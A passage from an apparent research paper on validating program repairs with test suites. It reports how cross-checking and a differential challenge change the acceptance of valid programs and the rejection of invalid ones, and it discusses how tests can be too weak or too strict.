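None of these comparisons isolates the differential challenge, because "cross-checking" also includes running suites on other repairs, the review, corrections, and the rules for selecting and merging suites. The separate acceptance and rejection rates are only weak evidence of its effect. With GPT 5.6 Sol, cross-checking raised the share of valid programs accepted from 58.08 to 64.25 percent, while the share of invalid programs rejected fell from 87.27 to 85.33 percent. A search for missing distinctions should mainly help to reject invalid programs,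 so the gain in acceptance probably came from removing unjustified demands and broken tests. With Kimi K3, both rates rose, and rejection rose more. Running the same system with only the differential challenge switched off would show how much that step contributes.

### Weak tests and incidental demands

When a task allows several implementations, a test suite can be too weak or too strict. In the second-largest-number task, the suite `f([1,2,3]) = 2` is too weak because it accepts `xs[-2]`. Adding a test that requires an error on the invalid list `[5]` would be too strict, because it would reject the heap version, a correct program, over an incidental detail.

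This also shows how a search for disagreements can make a checker worse. Two accepted programs disagree on the input `[5]`, and adding a test that requires one program's behaviour removes the disagreement. A test that required Matplotlib's canvas to be available after loading would do the same in that case. If a tester turned every disagreement into a test, the accepted programs would eventually agree on everything the search could find, even if half of the new tests were unjustified.

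Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their audit of 33 benchmarks and evaluations. Extra tests can expose missed faults but also reject valid alternatives, which aren't rare. In one study they cite, 45 of 177 correct patches differed in their code from the developers' version, and some changed a different part of the program. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many valid patches pass the extra tests as well as how many faults the tests catch. They also recommend keeping uncertain judgments in the results.

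A tester who finds a distinguishing input should therefore look for a requirement that determines the correct output before writing an expected output. If there is none, as with `[3,3,1]`, the task's author has to choose the correct output first.
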